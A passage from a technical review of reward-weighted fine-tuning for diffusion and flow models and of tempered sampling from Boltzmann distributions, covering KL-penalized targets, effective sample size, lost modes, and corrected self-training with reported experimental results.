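Corrected training raised the reward substantially but lost two thirds of the diversity. DPOK did better on both measures, both here and on the other two prompts, "Two roses in a vase." and "Two dogs in the park." The practical advantage of corrected training is that it ran on a consumer graphics card, while the default settings of DPOK and Adjoint Matching required a data-center card. Picking the best of six images kept nearly all the diversity and lost only 0.13 of the reward, but it requires generating six images for every one shown.

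Some loss of diversity is expected, because the pretrained model's images include many rabbits that aren't green, and the tilted distribution makes those rarer. The experiment doesn't show how much of the loss comes from targeting that distribution and how much from refitting on so few images, since nobody measured how far the final model was from the target. That distance was measured directly only in the toy experiment.

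### Penalizing departure from the pretrained model

Since the tilted distribution is also the optimum of the KL-penalized objective from the first section, a developer can optimize that objective directly, without importance weights. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues argue for this approach because the variance of importance weights grows exponentially with dimension. They also prove that the obvious version of the penalty leads to the wrong distribution. Uehara and colleagues had already observed this problem, and their more complicated solution is to train a second generative model for the starting noise.

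The KL divergence between finished samples is intractable, so developers penalize the divergence between paths that start from the same noise $x_T$. The optimum is then

$$p(x_T,x_0)=p_{\text{pre}}(x_T,x_0)\,\frac{\exp(r(x_0)/\lambda)}{Z(x_T)},\qquad Z(x_T)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{pre}}\big[\exp(r(x_0)/\lambda)\mid x_T\big].$$

Each starting noise vector gets its own tilted distribution with its own normalizing constant, so noise vectors that tend to produce better images don't become more common. Suppose, in the extreme case, that the sampler is deterministic and 10% of noise vectors lead to striking images. The penalized optimum still has 10% striking images, while the tilted distribution at $\lambda=1$ has 23%.

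The bias disappears if the finished sample is independent of the starting noise, because $Z(x_T)$ is then the same for every $x_T$. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this independence by adding enough fresh noise during fine-tuning. For straight-line flow matching, the variance of the added noise per unit of time is $2t/(1-t)$, which is very large near pure noise and approaches zero near the finished image. They prove that this "memoryless" schedule is the only one that lets the fine-tuned model generate the tilted distribution with any sampler afterward, including a deterministic one. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* (2026) restates the result. Path weights instead avoid the bias by comparing samples across all starting noises, and the refit then pairs the accepted samples with new noise.

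Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested their method on a text-to-image flow model. The reward was ImageReward multiplied by a constant, which corresponds to $1/\lambda$. With a multiplier of 1,000, a measure of human preference not used in training rose from 17.9 to 23.3, and diversity fell from 56.5 to 43.1. With a multiplier of 12,500, preference was 24.5 and diversity was 37.2. DRaFT-1, which follows the reward's gradient without a penalty, reached nearly the same preference score (24.4), but its diversity fell to 27.4.

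These multipliers are so large that the models can't have reached their targets. A multiplier of 1,000 has the same ideal target as 1,000 perfect rounds at $\lambda=1$, so the tilted distribution would consist almost entirely of samples with near-perfect scores. The diversity that remained must be partly due to the length of training as well as the penalty.

### Fixing the total exponent in advance

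The simplest way to stop at a target is to fix the number of rounds in advance. Since $N$ rounds at temperature $\lambda$ have the same ideal target as one round at $\lambda/N$, a developer who wants temperature $\lambda$ can run $N$ rounds at $N\lambda$. In the Gaussian example, the first round at temperature 2 gives mean 2/3 and variance 2/3, and the second gives mean 1 and variance 1/2, which is the target. Small steps also keep the weights in each round nearly equal. *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) uses this approach for models that generate text by filling in masked words, because weighting for the full target at once gives highly variable weights and causes mode collapse.

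Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo (2025), in *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning*, work out what one very small step does to the velocity. If $v_a$ is the velocity for the distribution proportional to $p_{\text{pre}}\exp(a\,r)$, and $u$ now stands for the usual regression target, then

$$\frac{\partial v_a}{\partial a}=\mathrm{Cov}_a\big(u,\,r\mid x_t\big).$$

The velocity shifts toward targets associated with higher rewards. In the Gaussian example at $t=1/2$, the covariance at $a=0$ is $x_t-2$, while the velocity at $a=1$ is $\tfrac23(x_t-2)$. A single step of size 1 would overshoot by 50%, but ten steps of size 0.1, each using the exact covariance, overshoot by 4%. Potaptchik and colleagues also derive a version without step-size error, which has the same ideal solution as ordinary exponential weighting. Its training target is the old velocity plus a small correction, so its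 gradients are less noisy for small steps.

Tilt Matching, used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the ImageReward score without a multiplier, raised the average reward from 0.19 to 0.45, while a diversity measure fell from 0.385 to 0.338. Adjoint Matching without a multiplier reached only 0.22. Both methods aim at the same tilted distribution, so at least one of them missed it, unless chance explains the gap (each average has an error of about ±0.07). With a multiplier of 100, Adjoint Matching reached a reward of 0.79 and a diversity of 0.336, nearly the same diversity as Tilt Matching.

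A fixed schedule doesn't correct its own mistakes. If one round falls short, the next adds its planned increment to the wrong starting point, and an extra round at the end would push the model past the target. Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, ran nearly the same method on an example with a known answer, in which two clusters had to move upward by 2 units. With 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps, the mean squared error in the mean was 1.67, 2.20, 2.16 and 1.59, compared with 0.004 for the pretrained model on its own distribution. The paper describes the target as recovered, but the square roots of these errors all exceed one unit, more than half the intended shift. Adding steps didn't reliably reduce the errors, which suggests that they come more from noise in each refit than from step size. Potaptchik and colleagues suggest correcting such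 accumulated errors with importance weights, which would combine a fixed schedule with the correction described earlier.

### An h-transform whose target moves

Doob's h-transform doesn't by itself give the loop a fixed target. *DOHF* (Guo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) defines $h$ relative to the model that currently generates the training samples, so each round aims at $w(x)$ times that model's distribution. If the generating model follows the trained one, the target moves every round, just as in uncorrected reward weighting.

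Their method estimates the correction at each noisy point separately. From $x_t$, the sampler draws several possible next steps and makes a quick guess at the finished sample for each, reusing the velocity it has already computed. The reward function scores these guesses. Averaging the directions of the steps, weighted by $w$, estimates $\nabla\log h$, and the network then learns the velocity

$$v_{\text{old}}(x_t,t)-\frac{t}{1-t}\,\nabla\log h(x_t,t).$$

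The first test used two clusters, one holding 99% of the samples and the other 1%. The weight was the probability that a sample belonged to the rare cluster. Guidance estimated from the frozen pretrained model raised the rare share from 1% to 15% after 2,000 updates, while DOHF reached 100% after 200. Unusually, further rounds change almost nothing in this example, because one perfect round would already produce exactly the rare cluster, and nearly all samples in that cluster have a weight close to 1.

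In the second, harder test, the model had to generate 12-by-12 tables of counts with prescribed row and column totals, taken from the birth and death months of 82 descendants of Queen Victoria. When the generating model was updated to follow the trained one, the output collapsed to nearly identical tables. Guo and colleagues solved this by generating every round's samples with the original pretrained model, which also keeps the target at $w\,p_{\text{pre}}$. The average standardized error in the totals fell from 0.80 to 0.21 after 300 updates, compared with 0.38 after 800 updates for frozen guidance. They attribute the improvement to samples that move toward the target as the model learns, but in this experiment the samples came from the unchanged pretrained model.

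In the image experiments, the generating model followed the trained one with a delay. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, sampled without guidance, the average ImageReward score rose from −1.81 to 1.12 over 2,000 iterations, while a diversity measure fell from 0.77 to 0.54. The delay slows the drift but doesn't give it an end point, so the final distribution depends on when training stops. Multiplying the weight $w$ by the ratio of pretrained to current density would restore a fixed target.

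### Guidance after fine-tuning

The methods above target the distribution the network generates without classifier-free guidance. Guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt and so changes that distribution again. Denker and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion's default guidance scale of 7.5 could give oversaturated images after fine-tuning. Images at lower scales looked cleaner and more natural, and the team used 5.0 for their final evaluation. If fine-tuning mainly changes the prediction made with the prompt, guidance multiplies that change too, which would explain the oversaturation. Their denoising loss doesn't involve the guidance scale, so users can adjust the scale afterward without retraining.

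Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also applied guidance to their fine-tuned model, although they had fine-tuned only the prediction made with the prompt. They call this combination unprincipled. Stronger guidance made images match their prompts better but reduced diversity. Guo and colleagues left 10% of the training prompts empty so that fine-tuning would adapt both predictions used in guidance, with and without the prompt. On GenEval, which tests whether images contain the objects and arrangements specified in the prompt, guidance then raised their model's score from 44% to 63%, while diversity fell only from 0.54 to 0.52.

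## What happens when good samples are rare?

When good samples are rare, a few of them carry almost all the weight, so the model learns from far fewer examples than the batch contains. Larger batches and weights that vary less with reward ease this problem. Reweighting cannot help if the batch contains no good samples, and once the model stops generating samples from a region, it usually does not start again.

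### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) of $N$ samples with weights $w_1,\dots,w_N$ is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) equals $N$ if all $N$ samples have equal weight and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. Four samples with weights 1, 1, 2 and 4 have an ESS of $64/22\approx2.9$.

In a large batch, the effective fraction $\mathrm{ESS}/N$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[w]^2/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$. Suppose the model generates a standard normal distribution and the weight is $\exp(bx)$. A standard normal variable satisfies $\mathbb{E}[\exp(ax)]=\exp(a^2/2)$, so $\mathbb{E}[w]=\exp(b^2/2)$ and $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=\exp(2b^2)$. The effective fraction is therefore

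$$\frac{\exp(b^2)}{\exp(2b^2)}=\exp(-b^2).$$

The tilted distribution is normal with mean $b$ and variance 1, so one round moves the model by $b$ standard deviations.

| $b$ | Effective fraction | ESS of 10,000 samples | KL of target from model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3,679 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 183 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.012% | 1.2 | 4.5 |

With $d$ independent coordinates and weight $\exp(b(x_1+\dots+x_d))$, both averages are products over the coordinates, and the fraction becomes $\exp(-d\,b^2)$. Moving one coordinate by a tenth of a standard deviation reduces the effective sample size by 1%, but moving 1,000 coordinates by that amount leaves one effective sample in 22,000.

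High dimension reduces the effective sample size only if the log weights spread out as coordinates are added. A reward that depends on a single direction gives the same effective fraction of the batch in any dimension. If the rewards in a batch follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, that fraction is $\exp(-s^2/\lambda^2)$, however many pixels the images have. Corrected weights tend to give a smaller fraction than plain reward weights, because they also include a density ratio that accumulates over coordinates and denoising steps. Denker and colleagues note that such weights are usually imbalanced in high dimensions.

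ESS is a rough guide to how many samples a target needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that about $\exp(\mathrm{KL})$ samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate averages, where KL is the divergence of the target from the sampling distribution, provided that the log weights cluster around their mean under the target. At $b=3$, this gives about 90 samples, to within a factor of about 20, while the effective fraction suggests 8,100. Learning to generate good images takes more samples than estimating one average, but ESS can still be too pessimistic.

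The measured ESS can also be too high. At $b=3$, most of $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ comes from samples near $x=6$, which a standard normal variable exceeds about once in a billion draws. A batch of 10,000 almost never contains such a sample, so the measured ESS is typically a few dozen instead of 1.2. Chatterjee and Diaconis likewise warn against using the sample variance to decide whether importance sampling has converged.

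### Regions the model never samples

If a region has probability $p$ under the current model, $N$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N\approx\exp(-Np)$. For a one-in-a-million region and a batch of 10,000, this probability is about 99%. When the batch misses the region, the weighted loss contains no example from it, even though the tilted distribution may assign it a large share of the probability.

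The effective sample size (ESS) does not reveal when a batch lacks good samples. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every sample in the batch fails. All the exponential weights are then equal, so the ESS is $N$, its highest possible value, even though training on the batch does nothing to improve the model.

Denker and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on good samples already within the pretrained model's support and may struggle where high-reward samples are sparse.

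Black and colleagues describe a model that overcame this problem. They trained Stable Diffusion on prompts that paired 45 animals with three activities: washing dishes, playing chess and riding a bike. A vision-language model described each image, and the reward was the similarity between that description and the prompt. The pretrained model never succeeded on some prompts, including "a dolphin riding a bike", but its images for those prompts improved during training. They attribute this to transfer from other prompts and argue that the model would probably never improve on the dolphin prompt if trained on it alone.

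Their explanation is plausible, since a network that learns to put a bear on a bicycle changes parameters that it also uses for dolphins. But they didn't report training on the prompt alone, which would have tested it. Partly correct images may also have provided some signal before the first success, because the reward was a graded similarity score. The run used their policy gradient method, DDPO, so it is only indirect evidence about weighted regression.

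### Can the model exceed the best sample it has seen?

A network can generate samples with higher reward than any in its fixed dataset, though Uehara and colleagues warn that this may be hard. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 standard normal samples with reward $x$, so its best value is typically about 3.2. If one round of training with weight $\exp(x)$ gives the network the ideal tilted distribution, 1.4% of its new samples exceed that value. It does this by smoothing between and beyond its examples. This works for a bell curve, but smoothing beyond the best images in a dataset may produce only blurred or distorted ones.

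Drawing fresh samples from the updated model each round lets training move the distribution much further. Moving the normal distribution by three standard deviations in one round leaves an effective fraction of 0.012%. Three rounds of one standard deviation each have the same ideal target, and the effective fraction in each round is 37%. Values that were rare at the start are common by the last round. This fits the advantage of fresh samples in the experiments of Fan and colleagues.

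Repeated rounds of training can work toward rare high-reward samples only if there are samples with intermediate rewards along the way. A reward that is zero everywhere except in one tiny region provides none. Each round also needs enough samples. Black and colleagues split a fixed number of samples across different numbers of rounds of weighted regression. Drawing fresh samples more often improved results up to a point, then made them worse. They kept the number of gradient updates per round constant, so smaller rounds meant more passes over fewer images, which may explain the decline.

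### How a loop can look finished after losing a region

A model can also stop generating a type of image it used to produce. In the Stable Diffusion experiment by Denker and colleagues, the training buffer held 64 images. If a type of image makes up 1% of the accepted samples, 53% of such buffers contain no example of it. The network doesn't lose the ability to generate that type at once, but training on these buffers does nothing to reinforce it. As the type becomes rarer, later buffers are even less likely to contain it.

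Importance correction doesn't solve this problem. Let $S$ be a part of the space that holds a share $\omega$ of the target $p^*$, and suppose the model matches the target perfectly on $S$ but generates nothing outside it. Then $p_n(x)=p^*(x)/\omega$ on $S$, and every sample the model generates has the corrected weight

$$W(x)=\frac{p^*(x)}{p_n(x)}=\omega.$$

The weights are constant, so another round changes nothing. A sample from the missing region would have a very large weight, but the model never generates one. *MDNS* (2025) gives a minimal example with two equally likely points. A sampler that always returns the first point has a perfect effective sample size (ESS) and misses half the target.

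Denker and colleagues prove that the free energy cannot rise, but it would level off at $\ln(1/\omega)$ above its minimum. A developer who doesn't know $\log Z$ can't tell that plateau from the minimum.

*Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) measured how misleading ESS can be on a target with eight clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that reproduced one cluster exactly had an effective fraction of about 99% while missing 87% of the target. Trained normalizing flows, a type of generative model with a computable density, covered two of the eight clusters and had effective fractions of 91% to 97% while missing 78% to 87% of the target. Xu also proves that if the model's log density differs by at most $\delta$ from that of the target restricted to the part the model covers, the effective fraction is at least $e^{-4\delta}$, or 96% for $\delta=0.01$, regardless of how much of the target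 is missing.

The same thing happens with molecules. In *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators* (2026), the competing model FALCON had a higher ESS than the paper's own model but had lost one of the molecule's shapes, even though that shape was in the training data.

*Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) explains that computing ESS on samples from the target would reveal the loss, but developers usually lack those samples. In reward fine-tuning, they can use the pretrained model for another check. The average of $\exp(r/\lambda)$ over pretrained samples estimates $Z$. By an identity that Xu proves, the average of $\exp(r/\lambda)\,p_{\text{pre}}/p_n$ over the current model's samples estimates only $\omega Z$. If the second average is lower than the first, this suggests that the model has lost a region.

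This check works only if the pretrained samples include the region. It also can't detect a model that reaches every region but in the wrong proportions, because both averages then estimate $Z$. ESS does fall in that case, so the two checks complement each other. Xu proves that no finite number of evaluations can guarantee that nothing is missing.

### Remedies and the bias each one adds

The simplest remedy is clipping, which caps every weight at some value $c$ and so changes the target from $w\,q$ to $\min(w,c)\,q$. In the normal example with $b=3$, suppose $c$ is about 403, the weight of a sample at $x=2$. Only 2.3% of samples have weights above this cap. Clipping them raises the effective fraction from 0.012% to 9.5%, but lowers the target's mean from 3 to 1.8. All samples above the cap get the same weight, so the model no longer learns which of them are better. If the loop recomputes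 corrected weights every round, this bias can fade as the weights even out.

Denker and colleagues accept a fixed share of each batch, which guarantees enough training data but limits how fast the model can change. At a rate of 10%, no sample's probability density can rise more than tenfold in a round, so a one-in-a-million type of image needs at least six rounds to become common. The rule also accepts 10% of a batch even when every sample in it is bad.

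**A larger temperature.** *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) describes two ways to meet the required sample size, drawing more samples or bringing the target closer by tempering. In the normal example, doubling the temperature halves $b$. Reducing $b$ from 2 to 1 raises the effective fraction from 1.8% to 37%, but the model moves only half as far. Further rounds can cover the remaining distance, and samplers for physical systems often use a series of temperatures.

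**Per-prompt normalization.** Black and colleagues divide each exponential weight by the sum of the weights for the same prompt, so that easy prompts don't dominate. This leaves the target unchanged when there are many images per prompt, but weakens the weighting when there are few, because a good image raises the sum that divides its own weight. With one image per prompt, the weight is always 1 and the reward has no effect. The same weakening occurs when users choose one of $K$ images.

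The filtering variant keeps the best 10% of images for each prompt, which also balances the prompts. But if every image for a prompt failed, the model would still train on the best 10% of them.

**Samples from other sources.** A developer can add samples that the current model would not generate. The pretrained model is the safest source, because the correct weight for its samples is just $\exp(r/\lambda)$ and it still generates samples from regions that fine-tuning has lost. For regions that even the pretrained model rarely reaches, Denker and colleagues suggest using samples from another method and give a more general formula for the path weights. This formula still requires the probability with which the other method generates its samples, which is unknown for photographs collected by hand. If the developer weights the photographs by reward alone, the model learns their style and choice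 of subjects along with their quality.

### Replacing the exponential weight

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GeMPO*, argue that the exponential itself is part of the problem. It gives a small number of samples most of the weight, which makes updates too greedy, and it learns almost nothing from poor samples. They replace the KL penalty with other measures of divergence. For a general divergence $D_f$, the distribution that maximizes $\mathbb{E}_p[r]-\lambda D_f(p\,\|\,q)$ has the weight

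$$w(x)=g\!\left(\frac{r(x)-\nu}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $D_f$ determines the increasing function $g$, and $\nu$ is a constant that makes the average weight 1. KL divergence gives $g(z)=e^z$. The $\chi^2$ divergence gives a linear weight, proportional to $r-\nu$ above the threshold $\nu$ and zero below it. Another divergence gives the square of that excess. Doubling the excess doubles the linear weight and quadruples the square weight, while doubling $z$ squares the exponential weight.

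Linear and square weights grow more slowly than exponential weights, which limits how far one exceptional sample can dominate. But they are exactly zero below the threshold, so they can remove a region completely, which exponential weights never do in an ideal round.

Ma and colleagues also tried weights that can fall below zero, down to a fixed floor, so that the model moves away from poor samples. The first column of the table compares the versions by their average score on six simulated movement tasks, scaled so that an older reinforcement learning algorithm (SAC) scores 100. The second column shows the predicted activity of generated DNA sequences, which was 0.17 for the pretrained model. The exponential result for DNA comes from RL-D², an earlier method with the same weighting.

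| Weight | Movement tasks | DNA activity |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 116.7 | 6.52 |
| Linear | 113.2 | 6.54 |
| Square | 117.0 | 6.77 |
| Negative, floor −0.1 | not reported | 6.95 |
| Negative, floor −0.3 | not reported | 7.45 |
| Negative, floor −0.5 | not reported | 5.62 |

On the movement tasks, the exponential weight did about as well as the square one and better than the linear one. All three versions adjusted their temperature automatically to keep the weights' KL divergence from uniform near a set budget. With 64 samples and a typical budget of 2 nats, the weights are about as spread out as nine equal ones. The experiment therefore controlled the concentration that the critique attributes to the exponential. The near tie suggests that a well-chosen temperature removes much of the problem. Automatic tuning has its own bias, because it lowers the temperature when rewards are nearly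 equal, which can amplify noise.

In the DNA results, activity was 4% higher with the square weight and 14% higher with the best negative weight. The comparison did not measure diversity, so part of the gain could come from a narrower set of sequences.

A one-dimensional test addressed lost regions more directly. The reward had two peaks, and the model started at the lower one. It stayed there in every trial with linear weights, and it didn't reliably reach the higher peak with square or exponential weights. It escaped the lower peak when the weights had a floor of −0.3. Lowering the floor further eventually made training unstable, as it did for DNA, where the result had a reported uncertainty of ±1.13 at −0.5, compared with ±0.03 at −0.3.

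## Can a model learn to sample a distribution known only by its energy?

A model can learn to sample such a distribution, at least for small systems. The developer starts from a distribution that is easy to sample, lowers the temperature in steps, and uses weighted samples from each temperature to train a model for the next. Current methods rely on conventional simulation to obtain the first samples, to correct later ones, or both.

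### A formula without samples

For many physical systems, a formula gives the relative probability of any two configurations. Under the Boltzmann distribution, which is proportional to $\exp(-U(x)/\lambda)$ for energy $U$, an arrangement of atoms whose energy is 2 units lower than another's is $e^2\approx7.4$ times as likely at $\lambda=1$. But the formula doesn't produce samples, and atoms placed at random usually overlap, which makes the configuration extremely improbable under this distribution. Statisticians face the same problem when they know a posterior distribution only up to a constant.

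The negative energy acts as the reward, and the model has to generate every shape of the molecule in the right proportion. A model that generates only the lowest-energy shape gives wrong averages, because the real molecule spends time in other shapes too. Image fine-tuning has a different aim, since users may be happy with a model that generates only excellent pictures.

The conventional way to sample from a distribution known only by its energy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which repeatedly proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it by a rule that preserves the target distribution. MCMC explores one energy valley well but rarely crosses into another. At $\lambda=1$, an attempt to cross a barrier of height 10 succeeds with probability of roughly $e^{-10}$, or about once in 22,000 attempts. A trained generator can place samples in any valley directly, but training it normally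 requires examples from the target distribution.

A model can learn from the energy alone. In *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning*, Negedly, Falkner and colleagues (2026) describe "training by energy", in which a generator with a computable density minimizes the KL divergence of its own distribution from the target. As the example with two peaks showed, this direction of the divergence favors covering a single peak. They therefore combine it with training on examples, which helps to avoid mode collapse. A ladder of temperatures can produce such examples.

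### Why a ladder of temperatures helps

Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be a distribution that is easy to sample, such as a normal distribution, and define $E$ so that the target is proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(x)\exp(-E(x))$. The ladder is the sequence

$$p_k(x)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp(-\beta_k E(x)),\qquad 0=\beta_0<\beta_1<\dots<\beta_K=1,$$

where $\beta=1/\lambda$ is the inverse temperature. Each level is a slightly tilted version of the one before.

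In the normal example from the previous section, weighting for a shift of $b=3$ in one step leaves an effective fraction of 0.012%. Six steps of 0.5 reach the same final target, and each leaves $\exp(-0.25)$, about 78%. The gain depends on refreshing the samples between steps. If the same samples go through all six, their weights multiply to $\exp(3x)$ and the final effective fraction is again 0.012%. With $d$ independent coordinates, each of $K$ equal steps leaves $\exp(-d\,b^2/K^2)$, so $K$ must grow like $\sqrt d$ to keep the fraction constant.

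Barriers also matter less at high temperature. At $\lambda=4$, an attempt to cross the barrier of height 10 succeeds about 8% of the time. *Progressive Inference-Time Annealing of Diffusion Models for Sampling from Boltzmann Densities* (Akhound-Sadegh, Lee et al., 2025) measured the effect on alanine dipeptide, a common test molecule with 22 atoms. In simulations of 50 million steps, the molecule left its main group of shapes 5.8% of the time at 1,200 K, 1.0% at 556 K and never at 300 K.

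### Corrected self-training

*Amortizing Tempered Sampling with Corrected Self-Training* (Nguyen, Dau and Thiéry, 2026) trains one diffusion model for the whole ladder, with $\beta$ as an extra input. Each level has a replay buffer, which stores a fixed number of weighted samples from recent rounds.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a conventional method, fills the buffers at the start. It takes a population of samples down the ladder, reweighting, resampling and applying MCMC moves at every level. The algorithm picks each new $\beta$ to keep the effective fraction near a set value, between 10% and 80% depending on the system. Each round of self-training then has six steps.

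1. Generate samples at level $k$ with the model, and accumulate their path weights.
2. Resample in proportion to these weights, which corrects the model's errors at this temperature.
3. Apply MCMC moves to every sample, so that duplicates drift apart.
4. Weight each sample by $\exp(-(\beta_{k+1}-\beta_k)E(x))$, which changes the target to the next level, and rescale the weights of the batch to average 1.
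5. Put the batch into the buffer of level $k+1$ in place of the oldest samples.
6. Once all levels have new samples, train the model on equal numbers from every buffer, drawn in proportion to their weights.

The path weights work as in importance-corrected fine-tuning, except that a process that preserves $p_{\text{ref}}$ replaces the pretrained model. The algorithm computes the weights from scratch each round, so it never multiplies weights from different rounds together. The two hottest buffers stay fixed because they already hold good samples.

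For all systems except alanine dipeptide, the regression target is the energy gradient $-\alpha_t\beta\nabla E(x)$ instead of the noise. The network has to learn the score of the noised distribution minus that of the reference, which equals this target's average at any noisy point. A target built from the noise has the same average but varies much more when little noise remains. Weighted training does not otherwise need the gradient of the reward, but here it needs one gradient evaluation per stored sample, which it reuses at every noise level.

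Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that the loop converges with buffers of fixed size.

### Results on five targets

Two of the targets are mixtures with independent coordinates. Each coordinate is near −1.5 with probability 20% and near 2.5 with probability 80%, so the target with 16 coordinates has $2^{16}$ clusters and the one with 50 has $2^{50}$. DW-4 is a system of four particles in a plane with two preferred distances between them. LJ-13 is a cluster of thirteen particles that attract each other at a distance and repel steeply up close. The fifth target is alanine dipeptide at 300 K.

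There were three competing methods. Temperature-Annealed Boltzmann Generators (TA-BG) fit a normalizing flow at high temperature, reweight its samples to the next temperature and refit the flow. The annealing method of Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues trains diffusion models at successively lower temperatures. Adjoint Sampling uses energy gradients to train a diffusion model at the target temperature only.

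After training, a user can take raw samples from the model, correct fresh samples by resampling them with their path weights, or draw from the coldest buffer. The table gives the energy error, the Wasserstein-2 distance between the energies of the samples and those of reference samples.

| Target | Initial SMC | Raw | Corrected | Buffer | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-dimensional mixture | 0.61 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 (TA-BG) |
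| 50-dimensional mixture | 3.93 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 1.03 | 1.07 (TA-BG) |
| DW-4 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.91 (Adjoint Sampling) |
| LJ-13 | 0.23 | above 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 2.26 (Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues) |
| Alanine dipeptide | not reported | 3.86 | 1.43 | 0.26 | 1.62 (Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues) |

On the 50-dimensional mixture, correction reduced the energy error from 4.304 to 0.321 and the distance error, which compares coordinate values, from 0.166 to 0.048.

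Correction also matters during training. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the path weights on DW-4, the samples still showed both preferred distances but in the wrong proportions, and the MCMC moves did not correct the proportions. When they left out the MCMC moves instead, the buffers filled with many copies of a few configurations, and training became slower and less stable.

### When uncorrected samples can be trusted

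On LJ-13, the raw samples had an energy error above 10,000, even though their geometric error, which compares whole configurations, was 1.499, close to the buffer's 1.465.

Both can be true because the repulsion between two particles grows as the inverse twelfth power of the distance between them. At a third of the preferred distance, one pair adds about a million units of energy. One such sample among 10,000 is enough to push the energy error above 10,000, while the geometric error hardly changes, because moving one particle a short way would fix the configuration. Raw samples can therefore show typical shapes correctly and still be useless for computing an average energy. The energy formula is known, so checking a sample takes one evaluation.

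How an evaluation treats such outliers can decide the result. Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues excluded samples with energies above 1,000 on LJ-13, which removed about 60% of TA-BG's samples. With this filter, they reported an energy error of 2.40 for Adjoint Sampling. Nguyen and colleagues excluded only infinite or undefined energies, and their own implementation of Adjoint Sampling had an error above 10,000. That error is therefore not comparable with the 2.26 in the table, which comes from the filtered evaluation.

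Correction can also make samples worse. It raised the geometric error on LJ-13 from 1.499 to 1.626, and the error in alanine dipeptide's backbone angles from 0.222 to 0.757, with large differences between runs on the latter. If a few samples carry most of the weight, resampling returns many copies of them, which may have plausible energies but cover the range of shapes poorly. The buffer avoids some of this because its samples have gone through MCMC moves, but it holds a limited number of distinct configurations.

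### How much the learned model adds

On LJ-13, the initial SMC samples were already more accurate than any the trained model produced (first column of the table). The experiment's settings imply about 35 million MCMC moves for that initial population and 3 billion more during self-training. Most of these extra moves helped little. In a separate test, raising the number of moves per sample from 20 to 100 cut the buffer's energy error from 2.31 to 0.37, but raising it to 2,000 reduced the error only to 0.27.

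Nguyen and colleagues also ran SMC alone with as many energy evaluations as the whole training run used. On LJ-13, SMC had an energy error of 0.26, compared with 0.32 for the buffer. On the 50-dimensional mixture, the buffer did better, with a distance error of 0.21 compared with 0.38 for SMC. Once the clusters of a mixture have separated, local moves explore each cluster but hardly change how many samples it holds. The model can place new samples in any cluster, and the weights then adjust the proportions.

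Self-training worked better than fitting a model only to the initial samples. On the 50-dimensional mixture, the raw output of a model trained on fixed SMC samples had a distance error of 0.398, compared with 0.166 when the buffers received new samples each round.

But the loop depends on the initial samples to cover every important region. A test with two equal clusters in 50 dimensions shows how a ladder can lose one. The cluster farther from the center of the reference distribution holds half the probability at $\beta=1$ but only 0.012% near $\beta=0.2$, so a population of 1,000 would average 0.12 samples there. With the same budget of energy evaluations, SMC kept this cluster in 3% of runs with 1,000 samples and in 85% of runs with 80,000, even though the smaller populations received far more MCMC moves per sample.

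In one run chosen as an illustration, the larger population kept the cluster at a 23% share, and self-training raised that share to 49%, close to the correct 50%. The smaller population lost the cluster, and self-training never recovered it.

### Cooling during generation

Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues start with short conventional simulations at high temperature, which must reach all the important regions but need not visit them in the right proportions. They train a diffusion model on these samples and then run it in a modified way that generates samples at the next lower temperature. They train the next model on those samples.

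Lowering the temperature takes more than multiplying the learned score by a constant. Halving the temperature of a normal distribution with variance 1 reduces its variance to 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 then raises it to 1.5. If we instead add the noise to the original distribution, the variance is 2, and doubling the score reduces it to 1 rather than 1.5. The method therefore gives each sample a weight that tracks such discrepancies throughout generation, and resamples along the way.

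These weights require the log density of the noised samples as well as its gradient. Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues train a second network to estimate the log density, which uses more memory and computation. The weights steer the samples toward the distribution defined by this learned energy, so an error in the energy changes the target. To limit the error, they add a loss term that trains the second network to match the true energy on clean samples. Without this term, the energy error on alanine dipeptide rose from 1.62 to 4.72, although the error in the backbone angles fell slightly.

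The main comparison on this molecule was with a diffusion model trained on a simulation at 300 K. With up to 50 million energy evaluations each, starting hot and cooling gave an energy error of 1.62, against 3.70 for the model trained on the 300 K simulation. TA-BG had an error of 86, but Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues ran it on atomic coordinates instead of the bond lengths and angles it was designed for. That figure, which Nguyen and colleagues reuse, is therefore weak evidence of how well TA-BG can perform.

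On alanine tripeptide, a larger molecule, a short simulation at 300 K reduced the energy error of the cooled model's samples from 88 to 2.6. The model trained on the cold simulation was still more accurate on the molecule's slowest motions, with an error of 0.53 versus 0.95 for the cooled model. The cooled model reproduced the main groups of shapes but not their exact proportions. Small energy errors seem to accumulate from one temperature to the next, and a short simulation can fix them but can't restore a lost group of shapes.

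### Extrapolating from hotter models

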